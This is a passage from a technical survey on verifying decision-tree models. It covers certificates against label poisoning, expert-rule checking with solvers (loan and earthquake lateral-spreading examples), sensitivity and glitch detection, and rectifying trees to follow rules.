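If one test scores far better than the rest, altering a few training cases cannot change which test is chosen, so Antidote follows a single path. If two tests have nearly equal scores, their score ranges overlap and Antidote must follow both. It can then certify the prediction only if both paths lead to the same answer. Each path can reach further near-ties lower in the tree, where there are fewer cases and each one affects the scores more.

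Meyer and colleagues think that how well the classes separate explains much of the difference between data sets. They measured the impurity left after the best first split, where lower means better separation. It was 0.30 for census income, 0.35 for drug use and 0.45 for COMPAS, which had the lowest certification rates. Despite its worse separation, drug use had higher rates than census income at most error levels, perhaps because its tree was shallower.

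A near-tie between classes in a leaf has the same effect. On an iris flower data set, Drews and colleagues could prove little at depth 1, because one leaf contained two species in equal numbers and a single case could decide its label. At depth 2, another test separated the two species and the predictions became more stable.

Near-ties can also affect some groups of people more than others. With 0.4% of labels wrong, Meyer and colleagues certified 50.4% of predictions for White women in the COMPAS data and none for Black people. The best first split was the same for both groups, but it separated the classes less well among Black people. The gap almost disappeared when they assumed that only White people's records could wrongly show no reoffending.

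The researchers trained trees on 10,000 randomly altered versions of the COMPAS data to look for fragile predictions. With 1% of labels wrong, they found a changed prediction for 15 of 100 people. They could certify 3% of predictions at that level, so most were neither proved robust nor shown to be fragile. With 3% of labels wrong, they found changes for 50% of Black women and 27% of White men, which suggests that loose bounds do not fully explain the gap between groups.

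A better search could settle more cases. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) combines proof and search this way for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples. Exact answers are possible for linear regression, but *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) describes them as currently impractical for decision trees.

### How much noise the whole tree can tolerate

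These certificates cover individual predictions, whereas Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, bound the error of the whole tree. They let an adversary replace a share η of the training cases with arbitrary ones, whose attributes as well as labels may be false.

They assume that some available test is always useful, meaning that if the two classes at a node had equal weight, the best test there would be wrong at most ½ − γ of the time. Then greedy growth by entropy or Gini impurity can still reach an error of about ε on clean data, as long as η is at most a constant times εγ.

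The proof works with the covariance between a test's outcome and the class, which measures how strongly the two go together. Replacing a share η of the cases at a node changes this covariance by at most 2η, so a test with a clear advantage keeps most of it and still lowers the impurity. For Gini impurity, the error on clean data ends up below

η + 12η/γ + ε

With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, corrupting 0.1% of the cases gives an error bound of 11%. Corrupting 1% gives a bound of 66%, which is worse than guessing. The proof also allows the tree to grow to about e^2500 leaves in this example. It therefore explains why greedy growth can resist noise, but doesn't predict how a real tree will behave.

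The tolerated noise rate could not be much higher. Blanc and colleagues construct data on which an adversary who controls slightly more than εγ of the cases can reduce the gain of every useful test to zero. The algorithm may then split on irrelevant attributes until the tree is enormous. Unlike many earlier guarantees for greedy growth, their main theorem holds however the attributes are correlated, although a further result on monotone trees assumes independence.

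### What poisoning experiments measured

Random errors in training labels are easier to withstand than deliberately chosen ones. According to *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* (2023), a two-class learner can tolerate uniformly random label errors at any rate below one half if its loss function is symmetric, meaning that the losses for the two possible labels always have the same sum. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 5% to 20% of the labels of handwritten digits, without targeting particular predictions, lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points.

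Flipping carefully chosen labels does far more harm. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) studied an attacker who knows the training data and the algorithm, and flips the labels that reduce accuracy most. They attacked forests of up to 15 trees and measured the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. The table gives results with 10% of labels flipped. One defence corrects labels that disagree with those of similar cases, and the other trains many models on small subsets of the data and lets them vote.

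| Data set | Clean data | After the attack | With corrected labels | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spam | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The defences worked best on the breast-cancer data, where a tree with a single test already scores 0.95. Certificates are also easier to obtain when one split separates the classes well. Calzavara and colleagues note that one flipped label rarely changes the root's test but is more likely to change a test deeper in the tree, where fewer cases determine the choice.

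Most of the certificates above allow for errors in at most 1% of the training data, while the attack results in the last table are for 10%. A bank worried about an attack that large can't rely on Antidote.

### Certificates from separate training sets

Recent work on training-data certificates has mostly studied models other than decision trees. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) looks for the smallest set of training labels that would have to change to alter one prediction, and suggests that a rejected applicant could use this set to contest a decision if any of those labels are wrong.

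Another approach changes how the ensemble is trained. The bank divides its records into separate parts, without looking at the labels, and trains one model on each. A wrong label can then affect only one vote. If 18 models reject an applicant and 7 grant the loan, switching five votes from reject to grant still leaves a majority of 13 to 12 for rejection, so no five wrong labels can change the decision.

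That count assumes that one wrong label is always enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with a certificate for each model. If each of the 18 models needs at least three wrong labels before it changes its vote, an attacker who must change six votes needs at least 6 · 3 = 18 wrong labels, so the ensemble's certificate covers 17.

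On a standard set of colour images, their method certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median test image than the older count, with a hundredth as many parts. They tested it on neural networks and linear models. In principle, it could also combine Antidote's certificates for single trees, but each tree would be trained on only a fraction of the records, which makes near-ties more likely.

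## Checking a trained model against expert rules

Neither a certified radius nor a training-data certificate guarantees that a model's answers make sense. A model could be robust and still reject people because their savings are high. To rule this out, a specialist has to state what the model must never do, and a verifier has to check that rule for every possible input.

### From a sentence to a formula

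Let f(i, s) be the model's score for an applicant with income i and savings s, where a positive score means approval. In the loan tree, approval scores +1 and rejection −1. The table gives four common kinds of rule, each of which must hold for all applicants:

| Kind of rule | The bank's wording | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Savings above 6 always bring approval | s > 6 ⇒ f(i, s) > 0 |
| Monotonicity | More income never lowers the score | i ≤ i′ ⇒ f(i, s) ≤ f(i′, s) |
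| Several attributes | Low income and modest savings bring rejection | i ≤ 4 and s ≤ 5 ⇒ f(i, s) ≤ 0 |
| Limited influence | Income alone moves the score by at most 1 | \|f(i, s) − f(i′, s)\| ≤ 1 |

A rule about all applicants is false exactly when at least one applicant breaks it. The verifier therefore encodes the model as a formula, as in a robustness check, adds the negation of the rule, and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy both.

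For the third rule, the solver searches for an applicant with an income of at most 4, savings of at most 5 and a positive score. An income of at most 4 leads to the left half of the tree, where only savings above 6 give a positive score. That contradicts the limit of 5, so no such applicant exists and the rule holds.

The last rule compares two applicants with the same savings, so the formula contains two copies of the tree. The solver can return savings of 5 with incomes of 4 and 6. The tree scores the first applicant −1 and the second +1, a difference of 2, so the rule fails. The bank can run both applicants through its real model to confirm the violation.

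### Four rules about sliding ground

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* applies this method to a hazard in which an earthquake liquefies wet soil and the ground slides sideways, often towards a river. The data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the earthquake of 2011. The ground had spread at 42% of them. The models use four attributes: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest river bank or other open edge, slope, and peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of the shaking in multiples of gravity (g). The rules are:

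- **A:** if groundwater is deeper than 5 m, do not predict spreading.
- **B:** stronger shaking never lowers the score.
- **C:** if the site is more than 2.5 km from an open edge and shaking is below 0.35 g, do not predict spreading.
- **D:** the same as C, but only where the slope is below 0.1%.

Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D. Checking D shows whether a violation of C extends to flat ground, where spreading is least plausible. The proofs cover only attribute values roughly within the range of the data.

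The study tested XGBoost ensembles and explainable boosting machines (EBMs). An EBM adds up one curve for each attribute and one surface for each chosen pair of attributes, all learned with small trees. Some models had built-in monotone constraints.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | fails | fails | fails | fails | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, monotone in all attributes but slope | fails | proved | fails | fails | 69.3% |
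| EBM | fails | fails | fails | fails | 80.1% |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | fails | proved | fails | fails | 70.5% |
| EBM, monotone in all four attributes | fails | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

Ordinary testing can miss such failures. A grid of 1.6 billion test points found no violation of rule C in the unconstrained XGBoost model, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay in a strip between 2.500 and 2.505 km from an open edge, narrower than one step of the grid. If that strip contains all of them, moving the rule's threshold to 2.51 km would make the model pass, so this failure depends heavily on the expert's choice of threshold. But the same model violated rule A at every groundwater threshold tried, from 3 to 6 m.

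Explanations of individual predictions can also hide a violation. At one site, groundwater was 5.65 m deep and the model gave a 91% probability of spreading. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction's score among the attributes, ranked groundwater as the least important attribute there. An engineer reading the explanation would have seen strong shaking, a steep slope and a nearby edge, and might have found the prediction reasonable.

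### Proving monotonicity one tree at a time

Rule B compares two sites that differ only in shaking, so checking it directly requires two copies of all 100 trees. This took 480 seconds for the constrained XGBoost model. A much faster proof checks each tree separately. The ensemble's score is the sum of the trees' scores, so if no tree's score falls as shaking increases, the total cannot fall either. All 100 queries, one per tree, succeeded, and together they took 0.6 seconds.

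This shortcut can prove monotonicity but cannot disprove it. If one tree's score drops by 1 at 0.45 g and another's rises by 2 at the same point, the first tree fails its query, but the total still rises. The constrained model avoids this problem because XGBoost restricts the splits and leaf scores within each tree.

### Why monotone constraints did not secure the other rules

A monotone constraint controls the direction in which the score changes, whereas rules A, C and D limit its value. The study's worked example has two trees. For groundwater deeper than 2.5 m, the first tree gives −0.1 if shaking is below 0.42 g and +0.05 otherwise. The second gives +0.2 within 1 km of an open edge and −0.3 farther away. Both trees' scores change in the expected directions, but a site with groundwater at 5.5 m, an open edge 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 g scores 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so the ensemble predicts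 spreading there and breaks rule A.

If a model is monotone in all four attributes, we can check such a rule by evaluating the model once, at the riskiest site the rule covers, as with the monotone loan ensemble. For rule A, that site has groundwater just over 5 m deep, zero distance to an edge, the steepest slope and the strongest shaking.

The fully constrained EBM fails rule A. The study describes the margin as thin because the solver's counterexample has a predicted probability of 50.3%, but a solver returns any violation, not necessarily the worst one. This counterexample has a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g. Increasing both can raise the model's score but never lower it, so the true margin could be much larger.

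The constraints lowered accuracy. Across 33 versions of the models, the unconstrained ones were 74% to 84% accurate and the constrained ones 67% to 71%. The shaking constraint alone lowered the EBM's accuracy by 9.6 points, and constraining the other three attributes as well lowered it by another 3.3.

### Training until the verifier finds no violation

A verifier can also guide training instead of checking rules afterward. Chen, Liao and colleagues (a different group from the one that built the multi-level verifier) did this for classifiers that detect online attacks in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021). The paper defines five main properties, several of which concern attributes that an attacker can change with almost no effort, such as the number of links in a tweet.

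| Property | What must hold for every input |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A rise in a chosen attribute never lowers (or never raises) the score |
| Stability | Changing one cheap attribute to any value moves the score by at most c |
| High confidence | If the model is at least 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing a cheap attribute cannot make it look harmless |
| Redundancy | To overturn such a verdict, an attacker must change cheap attributes in several groups at once |
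| Small neighbourhood | If no attribute moves by more than ε standard deviations, the score moves by at most c·ε |

Training alternates between a booster and a fixer. The booster adds a tree to improve accuracy. The fixer then uses an integer program to search for a violation, adds a constraint that rules it out, and retrains the model under all the constraints collected so far. When no violation remains, the booster adds the next tree.

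In one example, the model detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run many background tasks, so the rule is that more tasks must never lower a site's suspicion score. The verifier finds two sites that differ only in their number of tasks. The site with one task scores R₁, which is higher than R₂, the score of the site with three. The fixer adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂, which also covers all other pairs of sites scored by the same leaves.

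The fixer temporarily replaces each sharp threshold with a steep curve so that it can retrain the model by small adjustments. Retraining can change thresholds as well as scores, so the leaves may no longer form proper trees, but the verifier can still check the resulting sum of if-then rules. The procedure always stops, but it may not produce a valid classifier. In the experiments, it produced all 15 models the researchers wanted.

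| Task | Model | Malicious cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining websites | XGBoost | 100% | 0.3% |
| Mining websites | Four properties | 100% | 3.2% |
| Spam accounts | XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Spam accounts | XGBoost, monotone | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Spam accounts | Booster-fixer, monotone | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Spam accounts | Five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| Spam links | XGBoost | 99.0% | 1.5% |
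| Spam links | High confidence | 97.6% | 5.4% |
| Spam links | Stability | 92.9% | 3.3% |

The researchers call the losses modest, which is fair for the spam accounts. But for mining websites, false alarms rose from 3 to 32 in every 1,000 harmless sites. XGBoost's built-in monotonicity constraint also gave better results when monotonicity was the only requirement, so the booster-fixer method is mainly useful for other properties. Booster-fixer training took a median of 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about a minute for XGBoost.

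Enforcing the high-confidence property caught more spam links than removing the cheap attributes. An ensemble of the same size that used only expensive attributes caught 79.9% of spam links, while the model with the property caught 97.6%. That model can still use cheap attributes to decide borderline cases, but changing one of them cannot overturn a confident classification.

### Sensitivity to chosen attributes

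A model is sensitive to a set of attributes F, such as race and age, if two inputs that differ only in F get different answers. The two applicants with savings of 5 show that the loan tree is sensitive to income.

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, add a requirement that both answers be confident. With σ as the sigmoid function, they look for inputs x and x′ that differ only in F and satisfy

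σ(f(x)) ≥ 0.5 + p and σ(f(x′)) ≤ 0.5 − p

In an example with a television recommender, one attribute change moves the score from −1.1 to 0.7 and another moves it from 10.1 to −9.9. With p = 0.4, a change counts only if one score is at least 2.2 and the other is at most −2.2, so only the second change counts.

The tool SensPB represents both inputs with yes-or-no variables and the ensemble's score as a weighted sum of them. It rounds the leaf scores in a way that never loses a real violation, so if it finds none, the model is certainly not sensitive at that p. However, a pair it reports may fall slightly short of the required confidence. At the settings used in the experiments, the score fell short of the required 0.62 by about 0.1, so the model's answers for the two inputs still differed.

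The table gives average times for checking one attribute, with a limit of one hour:

| Ensemble | Trees | SensPB | SMT solver | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5.8 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| Cod-RNA | 80 | 8.3 s | 106 s | 346 s |
| Two handwritten digits, robustly trained | 50 | 15 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Particle physics | 100 | 20 min, some over 1 hour | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

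Ahmad and colleagues gave Veritas a harder task, which was to find the largest possible difference between two scores. Varshney and colleagues, whose tool SViM has since outperformed SensPB, point out that a violating pair may look nothing like real data.

Naik and colleagues count sensitive regions because a single pair also does not show how common the problem is. They found that regularization, which discourages overly complex models, reduced the count.

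### Glitches

All these checks need someone to name a rule or a protected attribute. A search for glitches can reveal odd behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. Suppose a university's model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but admits one with 8.65 who is otherwise identical. For three such inputs, x⁻ < x < x⁺, that differ in one attribute, Chandra and colleagues define the magnitude of the glitch as

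min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ − x⁻)

If admission scores 1 and rejection 0, the example has a magnitude of 1/0.1 = 10.

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees with four levels of tests. The tool Vikriti solves this problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) with three copies of the input. In its main experiment, in 2025, it found glitches in all 15 benchmark models. It handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half.

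Many of these glitches are small. With attributes scaled from 0 to 1, the largest glitch in an ordinary diabetes model had a magnitude of 0.112, compared with 0.022 in a robustly trained one. If the larger glitch spans a tenth of the attribute's range, the smaller of its two jumps in score is about 0.011, although the model's answer still flips twice.

Glitches are also much rarer than failures of robustness. The researchers found 2,352 robustness violations and no glitches near the test images for one model of handwritten digits. A glitch is only a reason to look more closely, since an attribute's real effect may rise and fall. Oncologists were needed to confirm that the dip in the breast-cancer model described earlier was an error.

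### Who decides that a rule is right

A solver does not check whether the rules it is given are sound, and a model that satisfies them is not necessarily good. For example, a model that never predicted lateral spreading would satisfy all four earthquake rules and be correct at 58% of the sites.

The four rules also have different kinds of support. Rule B comes from soil mechanics and should apply anywhere. Rule A adds a safety margin to an earlier finding that liquefaction has a negligible effect on the surface when groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 m. Rule C comes from Christchurch, where nobody had recorded spreading as far as 2.5 km from an open edge or at shaking below 0.37 g. Only four sites in the data meet the rule's conditions. None of them spread, but that is little evidence for a rule without exceptions. Engineers elsewhere would need to set their own thresholds.

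Even a sound physical law can conflict with the data. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) examines an EBM trained on the same earthquake, with elevation as a fifth attribute. The model's score fell sharply once shaking exceeded 0.51 g. An engineer would expect spreading at sites with shaking that strong and groundwater less than 1.2 m deep, but only two of the 35 such sites in the training data had spread.

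Hsiao and colleagues suspect that the model lacks an important attribute, such as soil type. Rule B describes what happens when the same ground shakes harder, but the model compares different places, and those that shook hardest may have had firmer soil. If so, imposing the rule makes the model less accurate in Christchurch, though it may help in a city where strong shaking hits soft ground. The researchers imposed their physical expectations by redrawing parts of the learned curves, which lowered accuracy by 4% to 5%.

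In security, experts can base rules on what an attack would cost. Chen, Liao and colleagues studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters sold for an average of $1,598, compared with $298 for longer names. The researchers therefore required that a longer name never make an account look less suspicious to the classifier, so that an attacker who wanted to use the name to avoid detection would have to pay for a short one. Such a rule can be useful even if honest users choose long names just as often as spammers do.

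Monotonicity seems to reduce performance much less for loans than in the earthquake study. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared boosted trees with and without monotone constraints on five credit data sets. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. The constraints reduced AUC by at most 2.9%, and typically by less than 0.2% on large data sets. The loss was greatest on smaller data sets with many constrained attributes.

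The way Koklev chose the constraints may explain part of the difference. Each direction had to make economic sense and match both earlier research and the training data. Koklev left attributes with mixed evidence unconstrained. This procedure tends to exclude the rules that would reduce accuracy the most, including correct rules that the training data happen to contradict.

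## Building expert rules into a trained model

A solver can show that a model breaks an expert's rule, but the bank still has to repair the model. It can add a corrected case to the training data and train again, but this may not correct the original error and can change many other answers.

### Retraining on one corrected case

Pruning by information gain reduced the loan tree to a single test, "grant if income is above 5". Suppose this tree grants a loan to an applicant with income 8 and savings 5 whom an experienced loan officer would reject. The bank adds the applicant to its 40 training cases as a rejection and grows the tree again from the same three tests. The high-income half now has 5 rejections and 16 approvals, and the savings test gains only 0.22 bits there. The minimum gain is 0.23, so that half stays a single leaf. Most of its cases are still approvals, so the new tree grants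 the loan again.

The result is worse with the minimum gain of 0.27 bits that produced the pruned tree. The extra case lowers the gain of the income test from 0.278 to 0.242 bits, so if income is still the best first test, pruning now removes it too. That leaves a single leaf in which rejections lead 21 to 20, so the tree corrects the one decision by rejecting every applicant.

Coste-Marquis and Marquis point out in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers* (2023) that retraining does not guarantee a correction, even for simple models such as decision trees. They instead study rectification, which changes the trained model directly. The rectified model gives the answers the rules require and matches the original model everywhere else.

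### Six requirements and one solution

Rectification rests on six postulates, which are requirements that any reasonable correction should meet:

1. The result is still a classifier, with one answer for every input.
2. Where the old answer already complies with the rules, it stays.
3. Where the rules settle the answer, the new model gives that answer.
4. If the rules contradict one another for every input, the model doesn't change.
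5. Only the meaning of the model and the rules matters, not how someone wrote them down.
6. Only the attributes and the answer matter, not any auxiliary symbols in the formulas.

For a model with two classes, exactly one operation meets all six requirements, because together they determine the updated model's answer for every applicant. If the rules demand approval or demand rejection, the third requirement makes the updated model give that answer. If the rules allow both answers, or contradict each other and allow neither, the second requirement keeps the old answer.

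When a model predicts several labels, more than one new model can meet the requirements. Suppose a model decides separately on a loan and an overdraft, and a rule forbids an overdraft that the model would have allowed. The new model can keep or reverse the loan decision and still meet the requirements.

The formula for the new model follows from the same cases. Let T stand for all the rules together. T(grant) is the condition under which the rules permit a loan, and T(reject) the condition under which they permit a rejection. Then

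must grant = T(grant) and not T(reject)

must reject = T(reject) and not T(grant)

new model grants = (old model grants and not must reject) or must grant

### Two rules for the pruned loan tree

Suppose the bank's expert gives two rules: reject if savings are at most 3, and grant if savings are above 6. The rules permit a loan when savings are above 3 and permit a rejection when savings are at most 6. They therefore demand approval above 6, demand rejection up to 3, and leave the cases in between to the old model. The new tree grants a loan if

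(income > 5 and savings > 3) or savings > 6

which is the original loan tree. Adding the rules separately shows what each does to applicant A (income 3, savings 5.9) and applicant B (income 4.9, savings 1), both of whom every version rejects:

| Rules added to the pruned tree | Correct, of 40 | A's radius | B's radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32 | 2 | 0.1 |
| reject if savings are at most 3 | 34 | 2 | 2 |
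| grant if savings are above 6 | 34 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| both | 36 | 0.1 | 2 |

The first rule makes the decision for B more robust, because a small rise in income no longer brings a loan. The second makes the decision for A less robust, because it puts an approval within 0.1 of A. Each rule corrects two training cases, and each new tree always satisfies its rules. But a tree can satisfy its rules without being robust, so the bank has to verify the new tree.

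It doesn't have to start from nothing. A rule that demands rejection only ever turns approvals into rejections, which has three consequences:

- An applicant whom the old model already rejected keeps the old certificate, although the exact radius may have grown.
- An applicant who still gets a loan has a new exact radius equal to the smaller of the old radius and the distance to the nearest input that the rule covers. With income 9 and savings 3.5, the radius falls from 4 to 0.5.
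- An applicant whom the rule covers is safe at least as far as the rule's own edge. B's savings are 2 below the limit of 3, so the rule alone certifies a radius of 2.

This reasoning depends only on which answers the rule changes, so it also works for an ensemble that took hours to verify. Properties of the whole model have to be checked again after a rule is added. For example, the pruned tree is monotonic, but a rule that rejected anyone with savings above 9 would make it non-monotonic.

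Rectification can't impose monotonicity either. Each of its rules specifies the required answer for a single input, but monotonicity, like limited influence, is a condition on pairs of inputs. Rectification could build in three of the four earthquake rules that researchers used as tests, but not the one about stronger shaking.

### Patching trees, forests and boosted trees

Coste-Marquis and Marquis build the new tree from three operations. To negate a tree, they swap the yes and no answers at its leaves. To combine two trees with "and", they replace every "yes" leaf of the first with a copy of the second, and for "or" they do the same with the "no" leaves. They then delete tests whose outcome is already certain and tests whose two branches are identical. The construction takes polynomial time if the rules are given as a decision tree. A single rule always has a small tree, but some sets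 of rules do not.

*Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct method for building a single rule into a tree. It checks each path and changes a leaf only if the leaf contradicts the rule and some input on that path could satisfy the rule's conditions. It replaces such a leaf with a short chain of tests, one for each condition that the path has not already checked. Inputs that pass every test get the rule's answer, and the others keep the old one.

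In one example, a tree in a loan forest rejects everyone aged 25 or under. The expert rule is that anyone who has a permanent position and earns more than $50,000 should get a loan. The method replaces the leaf for young applicants with a test of income followed by a test of position. The rule can't apply at the tree's two other rejecting leaves, because one is only for applicants who earn at most $30,000 and the other is only for applicants without a permanent position.

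Rectifying a forest means rectifying every tree in it. The trees then vote unanimously wherever the rule applies, and their votes are unchanged elsewhere. This takes time at most proportional to the size of the forest times the size of the rule.

Patching can put the same threshold into many trees, but the fast verifier for large-spread forests requires thresholds in different trees to be far apart. The bank can instead run that verifier on the unpatched forest and combine the result with the distance to the rule, as described above.

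Boosted trees need an extra step because their leaves hold scores. Coste-Marquis and Marquis split each tree into several yes-or-no trees, one for each leaf score, with the score as the tree's weight, and propose to rectify the result like any weighted forest. This method needs a small correction because some weights are negative. For example, a tree with scores of +1 and −1 becomes two trees with weights 1 and −1. If both output "yes" where a rule requires approval, the weights cancel, and the total of 0 is too low to approve a loan. The trees with negative weights must therefore output "no" in those cases, and the computation remains polynomial with this change.

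### Conflicting rules and wrong rules

Coste-Marquis and Marquis give an example in which expert rules conflict. A bank's model grants loans to high earners who have not repaid an earlier loan, and to low earners with debts. An employee supplies two rules, one granting loans to low earners without debts and the other rejecting customers who have not repaid an earlier loan. The rules contradict each other for a low earner without debts who has not repaid an earlier loan, so the model's original decision to reject that customer is kept.

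The rectified model grants loans to low earners who have repaid an earlier loan, and to nobody else. It rejects every high earner, even those who repaid a loan and have no debts, because the old model rejected them and neither of Alice's rules covers them. A method that changes the model as little as possible keeps every mistake that the rules don't cover.

If rules conflict, adding them one at a time gives a different result than adding them together, because the later rule wins. Suppose the bank adds "grant if income is above 9" and "reject if savings are at most 3" to the pruned loan tree. An applicant with income 9.5 and savings 1 keeps the old approval if the bank adds both rules at once, but is rejected if it adds the second rule last. When rules don't conflict, the order doesn't affect the answers.

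Wrong rules are a more serious problem. The method assumes the rules are more reliable than the model, and Coste-Marquis and Marquis leave faulty rules to future work. A rule has no weight or degree of confidence, so it overrides any amount of contrary data. For example, a rule that predicted spreading at the 35 Christchurch sites with very strong shaking and shallow groundwater would make the model wrong at 33 of them.

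A bank can count the training cases that a rule contradicts before building it into the model. A high count needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove the rule wrong, because the records may be biased.

### Rules that merely have no exceptions

Audemard and colleagues took their rules from the training data instead of from an expert. They searched for short rules that held for at least one training case and had no exception, starting with those that covered the most cases. They dropped any rule that conflicted with an earlier one, kept up to 100, and rectified the model with them. They repeated this on ten random splits of each of 13 data sets, using both single trees and forests of 100 trees, all grown without a depth limit.

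On the test cases, forests improved slightly on 12 of the 13 data sets. The F-score rose by 0.05 or less on ten of them. Single trees also improved on 12. The table shows values before and after rectification:

| Data set | Forest, F-score | Forest, nodes | Single tree, F-score | Single tree, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrowheads, types 1 and 2 | 0.78, 0.87 | 1,037, 25,144 | 0.74, 0.78 | 19, 33 |
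| CNAE | 0.86, 0.94 | 2,100, 39,332 | 0.90, 0.95 | 54, 3,531 |
| Biodegradation | 0.77, 0.78 | 12,612, 398,475 | 0.62, 0.69 | 189, 97,609 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.57, 0.58 | 77,957, 81,260 | 0.55, 0.57 | 772, 810 |
| German credit | 0.98, 0.98 | 5,457, 56,676 | 0.96, 0.98 | 64, 1,197 |

The biodegradation tree grew more than 500-fold. Adding a rule takes little computation, but it lengthens some paths and creates new leaves that later rules may have to change again, so a long series of rules can multiply the size of a tree. Audemard and colleagues reply that few of the models were readable before the rules were added, and that computing explanations from the larger ones still took at most about a second. Exact verification also stays fast for a single tree, but it could become impractical for a forest with 30 times as many nodes.

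A mined rule contains no knowledge beyond the training data, so it is part of the learning method. Its support can also be weak. In the 40 loan cases, a search using the loan tree's three tests would find the rule "grant if income is at most 5 and savings are above 6", which two approvals support and no rejection contradicts. These two approvals were treated as exceptions during pruning. Two low-income cases drawn at random would both be approvals about 3% of the time, and a search through thousands of possible rules will find many such coincidences. The better test scores suggest that the mined rules were right more often than wrong on these data sets, but not that any particular rule is true.

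Even a rule chosen in advance needs many supporting cases. If it holds in all four cases tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 53%. With 100 such cases, the limit falls to 3%.

An expert can justify a rule with knowledge that isn't in the data, such as a physical mechanism or a law, but a rule mined from the data reproduces any flaws in the records. If a bank never lent to anyone from a certain neighbourhood, the rule "reject if the applicant lives there" has no exceptions in its records, and rectification would make every tree in the forest vote to reject those applicants. A single false record can also create or remove such a rule, so a certificate against errors in the training data no longer holds after this step. Audemard and colleagues let users discard rules they don't trust, but this helps only if someone reviews the rules.

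### Turning a boosted ensemble into one tree

Some rules can be proved true of a model. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, in *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees* (2026), use such rules to distill a boosted ensemble into a single tree that imitates it. Whenever the tree and the ensemble disagree on an input, the method finds a set of that input's conditions that guarantees the ensemble's answer, whatever the other attributes are. These conditions certify the answer for a whole box of inputs. The method turns them into a rule and rectifies the tree to follow it.

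In their loan example, the tree grants a loan to a customer who earns $25,000 and has a permanent position, but the ensemble rejects the customer. A salary of at most $30,000 guarantees rejection by the ensemble, so the rule is to reject everyone in that range. The rule also corrects the tree's answer for customers in the same position who have never repaid a loan. Because the rule always holds for the ensemble, correcting the tree with it cannot create a new disagreement between the two.

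Retraining offers no such protection. For comparison, the researchers added the disputed input and up to about 100 similar ones to the training data, labelled them with the ensemble's answers, and grew the tree again. The table gives the share of test inputs on which tree and ensemble agreed, for trees whose depth the researchers had tuned:

| Data set | At the start | After retraining | After rectification | Corrections | Nodes, start and after rectification |
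|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 90.8% | 94.0% | 100% | 125 | 408, 9,322 |
| Biodegradation | 86.8% | 76.3% | 100% | 42 | 30, 57,826 |
| Australian credit | 87.4% | 79.5% | 100% | 25 | 45, 1,477 |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 86.8% | 93.4% | 100% | 11 | 29, 247 |
| COMPAS | 93.3% | 92.0% | 100% | 38 | 63, 193 |

Rectification was also much faster. With trees of unlimited depth, all the corrections on the bank data took 13 seconds, compared with more than two hours for retraining.

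The 100% agreement figures come from the same test inputs that triggered the corrections, and the researchers stopped when the tree and ensemble agreed on all of them. The figures therefore don't show how often the two would agree on new applicants. Full agreement on all inputs may be infeasible, because some boosted ensembles can only be matched exactly by a tree of exponential size. Since a certificate for the tree doesn't apply to the ensemble, a bank that wants the tree's quick, exact radii has to make its decisions with the tree.

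The tree also copies the ensemble's errors. On a breast-tumour data set, the ensemble used as the standard was right only 53.5% of the time.

The researchers wanted to explain decisions faster. They looked for an explanation with no superfluous conditions for each of 100 inputs per data set. A leading algorithm that worked from the boosted ensemble failed to finish within three minutes on 54 inputs from the bank data and 85 from a data set about contraception. Every search that used the distilled trees finished, in less than a second on average.

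### PyXAI and its limits

In *PyXAI* (2024), Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues present a free Python library that trains tree models, explains their predictions and rectifies them, which means changing a model to follow a given rule. They knew of no other library that rectifies tree models. The user supplies the rule's conditions and the prediction it requires, and the library returns a simplified model of the same kind. It can also import models from scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM.

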